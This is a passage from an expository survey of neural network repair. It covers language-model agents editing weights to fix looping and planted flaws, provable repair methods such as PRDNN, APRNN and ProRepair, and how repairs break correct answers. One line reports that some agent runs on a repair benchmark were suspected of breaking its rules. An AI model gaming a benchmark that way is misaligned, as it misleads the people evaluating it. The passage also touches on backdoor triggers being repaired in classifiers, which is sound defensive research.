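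The best-known repair concerned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often gets stuck repeating itself until it runs out of space. Astra could analyse the weights in Python and had a limited budget for running the model on practice problems. It traced the loops to one direction in the model's internal activity, which two layers were reinforcing. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction and column c of a layer's weight matrix holds what neuron c writes to the next stage, then the edit

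$$w_c' = w_c - k\,u$$

reduces the amount that the neuron writes along u by k. Astra changed 64 columns of 1,024 weights in each of the two layers. That comes to 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Before the edit, 93% of answers hit the length limit, so the model could hardly have scored higher whatever its mathematical ability. After the edit, 33% did. Maier notes that the edit removed an obstacle without adding any skill. The repair generalized beyond the practice problems and beyond mathematics, as the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%.

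However, each budget was tried only once, and the results varied widely. With 50 runs of the model, Astra reached 48.1%, but with 25 it reached only 14.1%. It barely improved Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, raising its score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by another critic, Pyke, that the gain on Qwen shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its next word. A developer whose model loops should probably try other sampling settings before changing any weights.

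### A conventional optimizer does better

Maier also points out that the original experiments included no comparison with simpler ways of stopping the loops. Salloum and Ali (2026), in *Tree-Ising*, supplied one. They turned the repair into an optimization problem, choosing the weight changes Δ in a layer to minimise

$$\gamma\, u^{\top}\Delta\,\mu_{\text{loop}} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{productive}}\|\Delta\, a\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\,(\text{number of changed weights})$$

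Here a is the layer's input and μ_loop is its average while the model is looping. The first term rewards pushing the output away from u during loops, the second penalises changing the output on productive text, and the third keeps the patch small. The direction u now also depends on the model's activity when it is about to conclude. Arachne's fitness function makes the same trade-off between fixing failures and preserving behaviour on correct inputs.

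The method allows only a few changes to each weight, such as flipping its sign or doubling it, and picks one candidate change per weight in advance. The optimizer then searches only over which of these changes to apply. It uses simulated annealing, which accepts some steps that worsen the result to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum, and accepts fewer of them as the search proceeds.

The optimizer's patch scored 54.6% on MATH-500, compared with 51.7% for Astra's edit under the same test. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.003). It also did better on the other four mathematics benchmarks, though the advantage was statistically significant on only one, and it changed 13% fewer weights than Astra's edit. Applying the recipe took 31 minutes and cost about $0.90, whereas Astra's whole run took 15.6 hours and cost $312.

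Astra had to discover the problem first, though. Salloum and Ali designed their recipe after studying Astra's published logs, reused the two layers it had chosen, and made the push 1.6 times as strong as in Astra's edit. Some of the 2.9-point advantage may come from the stronger push. Astra's own edit received scores 3.6 points apart in the two studies, a larger gap than that advantage, so the two methods are comparable only when scored under the same test.

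A second experiment relied less on Astra's work. On the larger Qwen3.5-2B, Salloum and Ali chose the layers by measuring which ones push hardest along u during loops, and set the strength without copying it from an existing edit. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 21.6% to 69.4%. This doesn't show that the scan would work on other models, because the two Qwen models share a layout and the scan picked the same two layer numbers in both. A gradient-based ranking on the smaller model had picked four different layers. Still, once someone knows what kind of fault to look for, a conventional optimizer can evidently write the patch at least as well as a language model can.

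### Search or understanding

Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that successful edits may come from search rather than understanding. The Qwen experiment made such a search possible. The instructions in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Anthropic's Claude, define one "forward pass" as a batch of 64 problems, so a budget of 50 allows up to 3,200 answers, which is plenty for trying an edit, checking the result and trying again.

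In his own experiments, Ahmed tested how well a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, could read weights. He gave it the weights of small image classifiers as text and asked it to work out what they had learned. It correctly separated the outputs for vehicles from those for animals in a CIFAR-10 network. When Ahmed reordered the outputs, it still found the two groups, but it named the classes in their usual order and got them all wrong. It also mistook networks trained on pictures of fast food for CIFAR-10 networks. Ahmed concludes that the model combined accurate local arithmetic with memories of familiar datasets. He did not test edits, and suggests only as a possibility that they come from search.

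In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a network's weights and a written protocol. The protocol had four rules for deciding whether a request for a radiotherapy plan could go to automated planning or needed a physicist. Claude had no data, could not execute code and had no way to run the network, so it could not search by trial runs. The networks had 433 parameters (weights plus the constants added at each neuron).

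The researchers planted flaws in the networks through the training data. For some networks, every training request that broke the rule protecting the jaw also broke a limit on the maximum dose. These networks could ignore the jaw rule and still get every training example right, but they then missed all requests that broke only the jaw rule. Other networks learned a shifted threshold for the spinal cord or a hidden trigger.

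Claude named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks and repaired all 16. The researchers compared its edits with ordinary fine-tuning, once at a constant learning rate and once on the networks' original training schedule.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Fine-tuning, constant rate | Fine-tuning, original schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks repaired | 16 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Labelled requests used | none | 200,000 | 200,000 |
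| Computing time | minutes to tens of minutes | 0.6 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Parameters changed | 1 to 53 | 378 to 431 | 432 or 433 |
| Correct decisions broken, of about 420,000 | 0 to 18 | 0 to 2,538 | 0 to 114 |

Fourteen of Claude's 16 repairs broke no correct decisions. Fine-tuning was far faster and also fixed the two networks Claude missed, but its labelled requests included the cases the network got wrong, so it did not have to find the flaw. Labelling took no extra work here because a short program can apply the four rules. The same program checked all 21 networks, including three healthy ones, in 0.4 seconds and found every flaw.

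The advantage of Claude's repairs is that a person can read them. The median repair changed three parameters, few enough for a physicist to check. But the low break rates apply only where Claude had found the flaw. In one network with a hidden trigger, it blamed the wrong rule, and its edit broke 1,181 correct decisions. It also edited a network that had no flaw and broke 2,018 correct decisions.

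Some of the successful repairs were also fragile. Claude wrote weights as large as 20 million, and two of the 16 repaired networks failed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for running networks quickly, because the numbers overflowed. Those two networks then sent every request to automated planning, including requests that needed a physicist.

These repairs also bear on the dispute over localization, because only one of them targeted the cause of the fault. To fix the shifted threshold, Claude adjusted the neurons that computed it. To restore the jaw rule in a set of pilot networks, Claude built a new detector out of neurons that the networks hardly used. Eleven of the twelve neurons had been active on fewer than 3% of requests. They had nothing to do with the original fault, but were convenient because they were idle. Gradient descent restricted to the same neurons repaired nothing, because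 an inactive neuron passes on no gradient.

It is less clear how much understanding this required. When a network ignores a rule, its weights on that rule's inputs are weak, and Nusrat and Nusrat found all 15 ignored rules and shifted thresholds with two simple statistics. However, they knew what kinds of flaw to expect when they chose the statistics, whereas Claude had to decide what to look for.

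A planted fault can also leave traces that a natural one would not. *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026) planted faults in two models that answer questions about images, some of them by rescaling weights. The language model repaired both models. The researchers then rounded the damaged weights back to the 16-bit format. Rounding didn't change either damaged model's answer to any test question, but the language model could no longer repair either one. Rescaling a 16-bit number usually produces one that the format can't hold exactly, so the extra digits probably made the unrounded weights stand out. The repairs had depended on how the faults were planted, and a failure from ordinary training would not contain that clue.

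### When the weights don't contain the answer

In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) built WEBench, a benchmark that separates two kinds of repair. In the first, the damaged weights and the task description are enough to compute the right answer and check it exactly. In the second, the repaired network has to do well on real data that the language model never sees. One such task is to undo the effects of training a photo classifier's last layers on wrong labels. Astra could write programs to analyse the weights and could run the network up to 50 times, but it could not train or fit anything.

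Astra passed all 59 repairs of the first kind and 25 of 79 (32%) of the second. The researchers made tasks harder step by step to find where Astra began to fail, so the 32% does not show how often it would succeed on typical repairs. All 54 failed repairs came from two of the four families of repair task, so a different selection of tasks could have given a quite different rate. To exclude impossible tasks, the researchers counted a failure only if they could demonstrate a solution within the rules. Across the whole benchmark, the failures they analysed came from assumptions that Astra had not checked, such as treating a nonlinear network as linear or guessing how large a repair should be.

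Repairs from automated testing mostly belong to the second kind, because nobody can derive from the weights alone what a foggy road looks like. Goworek and colleagues saw a similar divide when they asked Astra to write whole networks. Its network for the game Breakout played well, because a few rules about where the ball will land are enough. Its networks for handwritten digits averaged 50% accuracy, whereas comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82%.

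Feedback from simulation can supply some of the information missing from the weights. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) asked Astra and Claude Fable to adapt a 253-parameter steering network to a tractor with slower steering. Without simulation, Claude's repairs succeeded only occasionally. With 25 simulated trials, each model produced a working controller, and both controllers then steered a real tractor. One model edited the trained network and the other replaced it. Gradient descent produced more accurate steering but needed far more simulation.

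Language models remain harder to repair than these small controllers. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) found that no agent's repair of a language model came close to one fitted by gradient descent. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.40 out of 1 on their 13 repair tasks, with points added for improvement and subtracted for side effects and large edits. This average is a lower bound because runs suspected of breaking the rules counted as zero until someone reviewed them. The models are also improving quickly. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani report that Astra's successor, Astra 6.2, was much more accurate on 30 WEBench instances chosen from the tasks Astra did worst on, though the leading models still scored differently on tasks graded on unseen real data.

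## Repairs that come with a proof

The methods described so far can leave some of the listed failures unfixed, and the developer can't tell whether a better patch exists. Provable repair turns the failures into conditions in a mathematical problem. It either returns a changed network that meets every condition or reports that it found none. Some methods can also prove that no change to the chosen layer would meet every condition.

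### Why solving for a weight is hard

Most of these methods rely on the ReLU, a common type of neuron that passes on its total input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A neuron is active on an input if its total is positive. Take a network with one such neuron:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2\,\max(0,\; w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2), \qquad w_1 = 1,\; w_2 = 0.5$$

On the input (1, 2), the neuron receives 1 + 1 = 2 and the network outputs 4. Suppose the output should be at least 5. As long as the neuron stays active, the output changes in proportion to each weight, so a suitable change is easy to find. But changing a weight also changes which inputs activate the neuron. In a deep network, a change in one layer can switch neurons in every later layer on or off, and the output follows a different formula for each combination of active and inactive neurons.

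Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) note in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that solving this problem exactly is NP-hard even for a single layer, so nobody knows an efficient general method. An earlier tool that attempted it ran for days on a small aircraft network and repaired three points.

### PRDNN separates activation from value

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, PRDNN, avoids the difficulty by using two copies of the network. One copy keeps the old weights and decides which neurons are active. The other computes the output using those decisions, and only its weights change. On the input (1, 2), the neuron now stays active whatever the new weights are, so

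$$f'(1, 2) = 2\,\big[(1 + \Delta_1)\cdot 1 + (0.5 + \Delta_2)\cdot 2\big] = 4 + 2\Delta_1 + 4\Delta_2$$

The output must be at least 5, which gives the condition 2Δ₁ + 4Δ₂ ≥ 1. A change to w₂ has twice the effect of an equal change to w₁, so the smallest total change is Δ₁ = 0 and Δ₂ = 0.25.

The same works for any one layer of a deep network. If Δ lists the changes to that layer's weights and J_x holds the rate at which each output changes with each weight on input x, PRDNN solves

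$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_x\big(f(x) + J_x \Delta\big) \le b_x \ \text{ for every listed } x$$

A_x and b_x express what the output must satisfy. For a classifier, they require the right class to score higher than each of the others. The formula is exact for a change of any size, whereas gradient descent uses the same rates as an approximation that holds only for small steps. If the size of Δ is measured by the sum or the maximum of its entries' absolute values, finding the smallest Δ is a linear program, which standard solvers handle efficiently. The solver either returns the smallest change to the layer that meets all the conditions or proves that no change to that layer of the two-copy network can meet them.

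The result is no longer an ordinary network, and its output can jump. In the example, the old weights switch the neuron on at the border x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 0, which passes through (−1, 2). The original network outputs 0 at that point. After the repair, the second copy computes −1 + 0.75 × 2 = 0.5, so the output jumps from 0 to 1 as the input crosses the border there.

### From points to whole regions

A ReLU network divides its inputs into linear regions. Within each region the same neurons are active, and the output is a linear function of the input. PRDNN's repair never moves the borders of these regions, because the copy of the network that sets them doesn't change. PRDNN can therefore guarantee the output on infinitely many inputs. If the output meets a linear condition at every corner of a polytope (a shape with flat sides) within one region, it meets that condition everywhere inside the polytope.

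In Sotoudeh and Thakur's example, a network with a single input x outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at both x = 1 and x = 1.5. The output should stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The only border in that range is at x = 1, so checking 0.5, 1 and 1.5 is enough, with x = 1 checked from both sides because the output may jump there. Changing one weight by 0.2 gives outputs of −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7 at these points, so the outputs for every x between them are within the limits too.

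This requires finding every linear region that the polytope crosses. Their software can find these regions for lines through the input space of large networks and for flat two-dimensional slices in medium-sized ones.

### PRDNN against fine-tuning

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested PRDNN on three tasks. The first used SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, and 752 photographs that such networks often misclassify. The second used lines that each ran from a clean image of a handwritten digit to a foggy copy, so that the repair covered every strength of fog in between. The third used ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and ten flat slices of its input space that contained violations of a safety rule.

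The table compares PRDNN with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. For the first two tasks, it shows the fine-tuning setting that lost less accuracy. These papers call accuracy lost on other inputs "drawdown". The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Task | Method | Time | Accuracy lost elsewhere | Accuracy gained on similar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 752 photographs | PRDNN | 8 minutes | 5.3 | not measured |
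| | Fine-tuning | 2.6 hours | 13.4 | not measured |
| 10 fog lines | PRDNN | 2 minutes | 1.3 | 30.7 |
| | Fine-tuning | 0.6 seconds | 8.3 | 27.5 |
| 100 fog lines | PRDNN | 11 minutes | 2.4 | 42.9 |
| | Fine-tuning | 1.6 seconds | 3.2 | 60.0 |
| Aircraft slices | PRDNN | 21 seconds | 0 | 94.7 |
| | Fine-tuning | stopped after 78 minutes | 11.9 | 96.0 |

Fine-tuning also corrected the network's errors on all 752 photographs. Running a network on a finite list of inputs is enough to check that it gets them right, so a proof adds little certainty. The linear program is still useful because it keeps the change to the layer small, needs no learning rate, and shows when a layer can't be repaired. With 752 photographs, it proved that no solution existed for two of SqueezeNet's ten repairable layers.

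The 5.3-point loss is somewhat optimistic, because it is the result for whichever layer lost the least accuracy on the roughly 500 test images. A developer would have to choose the layer using one set of images and measure the loss on another.

In the fog experiment, PRDNN did better with ten lines, but fine-tuning generalized much better with a hundred. The original network got 19.5% of foggy test digits right, so PRDNN's gain of 42.9 points means it fixed at least 53% of the failures. Fine-tuning fixed at least 75%. But fine-tuning depended heavily on its settings. At a higher learning rate, it lost 31 points of accuracy with 100 lines and never produced a working network with 50. It also gave no guarantee about the points on each line that it hadn't sampled.

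On the aircraft task, a more limited form of fine-tuning came close to matching PRDNN's results. It changed one layer, penalized large changes and stopped early. When it changed either of the last two layers, it fixed every held-out violation and lost less than 1% accuracy, but it left between 10 and 50 of the sampled repair points wrong.

### APRNN keeps the original architecture

Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the second copy. Their method, APRNN, adds conditions that stop neurons from switching on or off at the listed inputs. In the example with one neuron, the extra condition is

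$$(1 + \Delta_1)\cdot 1 + (0.5 + \Delta_2)\cdot 2 \ge 0$$

The change Δ₂ = 0.25 satisfies it, so the ordinary network with the new weight outputs exactly 5. APRNN can change the weights of one layer and the biases (the constants added at each neuron) of that layer and all later ones. The extra conditions rule out any repair that works by switching a neuron on or off, so a repair may exist even when APRNN finds none.

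Correcting a network's outputs at the corners of an input polytope doesn't guarantee correct outputs inside it if the polytope crosses a border between linear regions. Tao and colleagues give the example of a network whose output must stay at or below 0.4 for every input from 1.5 to 3. Repairing the two endpoints leaves an output of 0.532 at 2. APRNN first adjusts the weights so that the same neurons are active at every corner. The whole polytope then lies in one linear region, so correcting the corners corrects every point inside.

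This removes the need to find the linear regions, but the number of corners limits which boxes are practical to repair. A box in d dimensions has 2^d corners. APRNN took 3.7 hours to repair a network over a 16-dimensional box, which has 65,536 corners. Allowing every pixel to vary in a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit would give a box with 2^784 corners.

### REASSURE patches one linear region

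Even a small change to the weights can change the output on any input. REASSURE, the method in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021), therefore leaves the weights unchanged. It adds a small patch network that changes the output only in the linear region containing the failure and just outside it.

In their example, two inputs range from 0 to 1 and the output should stay between 0 and 2, but the network outputs 2.6 at (0.9, 0.9). A linear program finds the smallest correction that works throughout A:

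$$p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$$

At (0.9, 0.9), this lowers the output by 0.9, to 1.7. A second small network, g, outputs 1 inside A and falls quickly to 0 outside. The repaired network is

$$f(x) + \max\big(0,\; p(x) + g(x) - 1\big) - \max\big(0,\; -p(x) + g(x) - 1\big)$$

Inside A, g is 1 and the two added terms sum to p(x). Where g is 0, both terms are zero because p(x) stays between −1 and 1. The repaired network's output has no jumps and is unchanged for inputs away from A.

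Tao and colleagues compared the three methods with a lookup table, using 100 foggy digits as the repair set and 9,000 others to measure the gain. All four corrected every digit in the repair set.

| Method | Three-layer network: lost / gained / time | Nine-layer network: lost / gained / time |
|---|---|---|
| APRNN | 1.3 / 31.5 / 5 seconds | 1.4 / 24.7 / 6 minutes |
| PRDNN | 2.1 / 23.3 / 3 minutes | 3.9 / 6.6 / 15 seconds |
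| REASSURE | 0 / 0 / 8 minutes | 0 / 0 / 4.3 hours |
| Lookup table | 0 / 0 / under 1 second | 0 / 0 / under 1 second |

REASSURE's results match those of the lookup table. Its guarantee extends to every input in the same linear region as a repaired input, but the regions are so small that the repairs brought no gain on the other 9,000 foggy digits. Each patch also adds 164,851 parameters to the three-layer network, which has 89,610. In another test, 500 patches increased a network from about 150,000 parameters to 318 million, and classifying one image then took a minute.

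Tao and colleagues also report that when two failures in one linear region need conflicting corrections, REASSURE returns a wrong network without a warning. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023), which presents a rival method, found that REASSURE made the network perform considerably worse inside the repaired regions.

APRNN worked on much larger networks than the earlier methods. It repaired ResNet152 and VGG19, ImageNet classifiers with 60 million and 144 million parameters, on 50 foggy photographs each in under an hour. PRDNN ran out of memory on both. Accuracy on clean photographs fell by 1.3 points on ResNet152 and 0.02 on VGG19. Accuracy on similar foggy images rose by 19 and 23 points, but these images were the same 50 photographs with thinner or thicker fog.

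APRNN performed poorly on networks with smooth activation functions. On a small digit-recognition network that used GELU, the activation function in most Transformers, repairing 100 digits reduced accuracy by 42 percentage points.

### Repairing vision transformers

Nawas, Tao and Thakur's *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* avoids smooth neurons by changing only the last layer. No neuron comes after it, so the scores are linear in its weights. The remaining difficulty is the size of the standard linear program, which needs about 1,000 conditions per image for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

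PRoViT changes only the weights for classes that appear in the repair set. It also requires the right class to score higher than the highest score the original network gave to any class. The scores of classes outside the repair set stay the same, so this one condition ensures that the right class outscores all of them. For 700 images from 14 classes, the number of conditions falls from 700,000 to 10,500 and the time from almost eight hours to about four minutes.

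PRoViT can also fine-tune the last layer until every listed image is classified correctly, or fine-tune briefly and then finish with the linear program. Nawas and colleagues count all three versions as provable, even fine-tuning alone, because each ends with a network that classifies the whole list correctly. The table shows results for ViT-L/32, a large vision transformer, on photographs altered to show fog, frost, snow or bright light. Each cell gives the accuracy lost on clean photographs and the accuracy gained on similar altered ones.

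| Method | 2,000 images, 4 classes | 10,000 images, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all layers | 76.8 / 24.7 | timed out |
| Last layer, linear program | 0.01 / 43.8 | 0.02 / 31.7 |
| Last layer, fine-tuning | 0.2 / 53.4 | 3.2 / 36.2 |
| Last layer, both | 0.1 / 49.1 | 0.7 / 37.8 |

Fine-tuning all layers reduced the network's accuracy on clean photographs from 77.0% to about 0.2%, less than a network could get by predicting only the four classes in the repair set. This fine-tuning is a weak baseline because it used only images from those four classes and continued until the network classified every image correctly. A developer who mixed in original training data would probably do much better.

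PRoViT's gains may also look larger than they are, because the similar images came only from the classes in the repair set. Like some of Arachne's patches, a repair could score well just by making the network favor one answer, such as "traffic light" in fog. The clean photographs used to measure the loss would not show whether the network had become worse at recognizing other objects in fog. Measuring that would require foggy photographs from the other 996 classes.

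Changing only the last layer works better for vision transformers than for older designs. With the same 2,000 images, the linear program lowered ResNet152's accuracy by 11.3 points, and fine-tuning the last layer lowered it by 77.9 points. Nawas and colleagues leave explaining this to future work.

### ProRepair changes the early layers

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis and Property Refinement* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProRepair, a method that changes a network's earlier layers and leaves the last ones unchanged. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features.

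For each failure, ProRepair looks for a small box of feature values that the last layers are certain to classify correctly. It starts with a box around the failing image's features and moves it step by step. It then trains the earlier layers by gradient descent to bring the image's features to the centre of the box, and the image is guaranteed to be classified correctly once they are inside. ProRepair stops when every listed image passes and reports failure if it runs out of attempts.

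Certifying a box, or a region of inputs, requires a verifier, a program that calculates limits on what a network can output. The verifier replaces each neuron's bent response with straight lines above and below it. If a ReLU neuron's total input z lies between −1 and 3, for example, its output can't exceed

$$\tfrac{3}{4}(z + 1)$$

At z = 0 this limit is 0.75, although the neuron outputs 0. Such errors add up over the layers, so the verifier may fail to confirm a correct network. When this happens for a region, ProRepair looks for an input in it that breaks the rule badly and repairs the network on that input. It then cuts the region in half, since smaller regions give tighter limits, and tries again. The method doesn't need to visit corners or keep neurons from switching.

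On a digit network with 100 corrupted images in each repair set, ProRepair generalized best. The table gives averages over 15 kinds of corruption.

| Network | Accuracy, clean digits | Accuracy, other corrupted digits | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 75.3% | |
| ProRepair | 95.6% | 88.1% | 1.6 seconds |
| APRNN | 93.4% | 80.3% | 100 seconds |
| PRDNN | 93.8% | 76.7% | 5 seconds |
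| REASSURE | 96.3% | 75.4% | 32 minutes |

The difference was larger for backdoors. A traffic-sign classifier with 97.5% accuracy kept 97.3% after ProRepair corrected its output on 50 images containing the attacker's trigger. Its accuracy fell to 23.0% when repaired with PRDNN and 19.8% with APRNN. I-REPAIR, which fine-tunes selected weights and also used clean training images, kept accuracy at 96.8%. After that repair, the classifier got 67% of other triggered images right, compared with 95% after ProRepair.

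Ma and colleagues tested region repair on 36 ACAS Xu networks that broke one safety rule. ProRepair repaired all 36, each in under 21 seconds, and APRNN repaired eight. The comparison probably understates what APRNN can do, because Tao and colleagues had already used it to repair one of the other 28 networks for five rules at once. They had divided the inputs into 27,600 pieces, whereas Ma and colleagues gave APRNN somewhat more than 500.

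ProRepair also handled regions with many more dimensions. In its most ambitious test, all 784 pixels of a digit could vary, each by at most 0.001, and 49 of 50 repairs succeeded. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in the usual 256 shades, neighbouring shades are about 0.004 apart, so only one of the infinitely many points in such a region is an image that could be stored in a normal file.

### What the proof covers

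A repair of listed points guarantees that the network gives the specified output at each point. If a test generator mislabels an image, the repaired network will provably give the wrong answer for that image. All these papers measure the gains on similar inputs and the losses elsewhere, but do not prove them.

A region guarantee covers untested inputs, but someone has to know the right answer throughout the region. This is possible for ACAS Xu because the network has only five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. An engineer can state a rule that covers every situation in which the other aircraft is distant and slow. Tao and colleagues' repair took 102 seconds and covered all valid inputs for five such rules, so no further test can find a violation of those rules in the repaired network. But a rule may only exclude certain advice, so a network that obeys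 it can still give poor advice. Tao and colleagues did not report how the repair changed the network's other answers.

Some rules can't be expressed directly in a linear program. The rule in Sotoudeh and Thakur's aircraft experiment allowed either of two pieces of advice, and a linear program can't express "or". At each corner, they instead required whichever of the two the original network had scored higher there. The repaired network satisfies the original rule, but this stricter requirement could have left the linear program with no solution even if a repair satisfying the original rule existed.

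Images are harder, because a region of pixel values rarely matches the set of images someone wants to repair. To make a digit network handle rotation, Tao and colleagues took five foggy images of the digit 8, rotated each to seven angles ten degrees apart, and repaired the network on the polytope with those seven images as its corners. The points inside are blends of the corners. A blend of an upright 8 and one rotated by ten degrees looks like a double exposure, and an 8 rotated by five degrees generally isn't in the polytope. The repair still raised accuracy on the five digits, tested at every whole degree, from 36% to 99%, so it worked on in-between rotations that the proof generally doesn't cover.

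A test generator finds individual failing inputs. To turn one into a region, a person has to decide how far around it the same answer is correct, then describe that region in terms of the network's inputs.

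## What repairs break

Provable repairs reduced accuracy on images outside the repair set, and Arachne's patches made the network classify more cats correctly but fewer dogs. Both losses occurred because every input passes through the same weights, so changing them to fix some inputs can change the results for others.

### Why fixing one answer changes others

Take the last layer of a classifier, where the score for "dog" is w · h. Here h lists how active each neuron in the previous layer is, and w holds the weights from those neurons to the dog score. Suppose the network calls a cat a dog, and the cat's activity is h_f. The most economical way to lower its dog score is to subtract a multiple c of h_f from w. On any other input with activity h, the dog score then changes by

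$$(w - c\,h_f)\cdot h - w \cdot h = -c\,(h_f \cdot h)$$

Suppose the cat produces activity h_f = (2, 1, 0) and c = 1. The cat's dog score falls by 5, as intended. The dog score of a real dog with activity (1, 0, 3) also falls, by 2, because the first neuron is active on both pictures. If "dog" led the next class by less than 2, the network now misclassifies that picture. An input with activity (0, 0, 4) shares no active neuron with the cat and keeps its dog score. A gradient step on a single failure changes the weights of any ordinary layer in this way, so the side effects are largest on inputs that the network processes similarly to the failure.

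The margin is how far the right class's score is above the next highest. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) note that inputs with small margins flip most easily, although confident answers can flip too.

Ordinary training also makes some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. In *NeuRecover*, Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues at Fujitsu counted the test images for which this happened during the last of ten epochs. The table gives averages over several runs.

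| Dataset and network | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 907 | 734 | +1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 477 | 488 | −0.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 8 layers | 251 | 257 | −0.05 |
| Traffic signs, 8 layers | 167 | 194 | −0.2 |

On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy hardly moved while about 500 of 10,000 answers switched.

Retraining a network from scratch also changes some of its answers. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two copies of ResNet-152 that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those are images that only the first copy gets right, replacing it with the second gives a break rate of about 6.6% without any attempt at repair.

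Such swaps matter even when accuracy stays the same, because engineers who have examined each known failure for safety must also examine the new ones. You and colleagues give the example of doctors who know where a diagnostic system tends to go wrong. After an update, the system makes errors in cases where the doctors have learned to trust it. None of the 16 repair methods that You and colleagues tested was best at fixing failures while also improving accuracy and preserving robustness, fairness and previously correct answers.

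### NeuRecover uses the training history

NeuRecover tries to avoid regressions by choosing weights more carefully. Its designers assumed that a failure is easier to fix if the network got that input right earlier in training. The method works as follows:

1. It runs the repair set through two saved versions of the network, one from the end of training and one from an epoch earlier. Inputs that went from right to wrong have regressed, and inputs that went from wrong to right have improved.
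2. It measures how much each weight changed between the two versions. For each group of inputs, it also measures the gradient of the loss and how much the weight passes forward, much as Arachne does.
3. It lists the top-ranked weights for each of these five measurements and combines the lists:

$$W = \big(B_{\text{reg}} \cap F_{\text{reg}}\big) \cap W_{\text{diff}} \setminus \big(B_{\text{imp}} \cap F_{\text{imp}}\big)$$

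4. It searches for new values for the weights in W with particle swarm optimization.

B is the set of weights that rank highest by gradient, and F is the set that rank highest by forward contribution. The labels reg and imp show whether the ranking uses regressed or improved inputs. W_diff is the set of weights that changed most. Suppose weights 2, 3 and 4 are in both B and F for the regressed inputs, but only weights 2 and 3 are in W_diff. If weight 3 is also in both B and F for the improved inputs, NeuRecover changes only weight 2.

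The search scores each candidate repair by the share of failures it fixes and the share of correctly handled inputs it keeps correct. Arachne samples the correctly handled inputs at random, whereas NeuRecover picks the ones with the highest loss, which are likely to lie near a decision boundary and break first.

Tokui and colleagues compared NeuRecover with retraining and with their own implementation of the 2019 version of Arachne, whose code was not public. They set aside a fifth of the training data for repair and measured the results on the standard test images. When the goal was to repair failures of every kind, retraining raised accuracy on all nine combinations of network and dataset, while NeuRecover raised it on only two.

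They then targeted one kind of error per dataset: cats misclassified as dogs on CIFAR-10 and shirts misclassified as T-shirts on Fashion-MNIST. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of failures on the targeted class that the method repaired, and the second is the break rate over all classes.

| Dataset and network | NeuRecover | Arachne (2019 version) | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 12.4 / 1.8 | 37.6 / 6.5 | 35.9 / 12.7 |
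| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 4.6 / 0.5 | 33.2 / 3.7 | 17.3 / 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 5.9 / 2.0 | 49.4 / 23.7 | 9.4 / 8.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 8 layers | 8.2 / 0.5 | 19.1 / 2.9 | 22.5 / 3.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG16 | 2.0 / 0.3 | 9.5 / 0.7 | 15.3 / 2.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG19 | 2.0 / 0.2 | 70.3 / 15.7 | 9.2 / 2.3 |

NeuRecover's break rate stayed below 2% on five networks and was 2.035% on the sixth. But it repaired only 2% to 12% of the failures. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, that is about 16 cats, against roughly 40 broken images. For each targeted failure repaired, NeuRecover broke about two to five correct inputs, Arachne three to five and retraining four to nine. NeuRecover's advantage over Arachne therefore comes largely from changing less. (All three methods also fixed some failures outside the target, which is why NeuRecover's accuracy on that VGG16 network rose by a third of a point.)

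Retraining may look worse here than it needs to, because Tokui and colleagues retrained from scratch and did not test fine-tuning the existing weights.

The fitness function affected the break rate more than the training history did. Removing the improved inputs from the formula raised the break rate in seven of nine cases, mostly by a few percentage points or less. Replacing the fitness function with Arachne's raised the rate in eight of nine, for instance from 5% to 20% on the 8-layer CIFAR-10 network.

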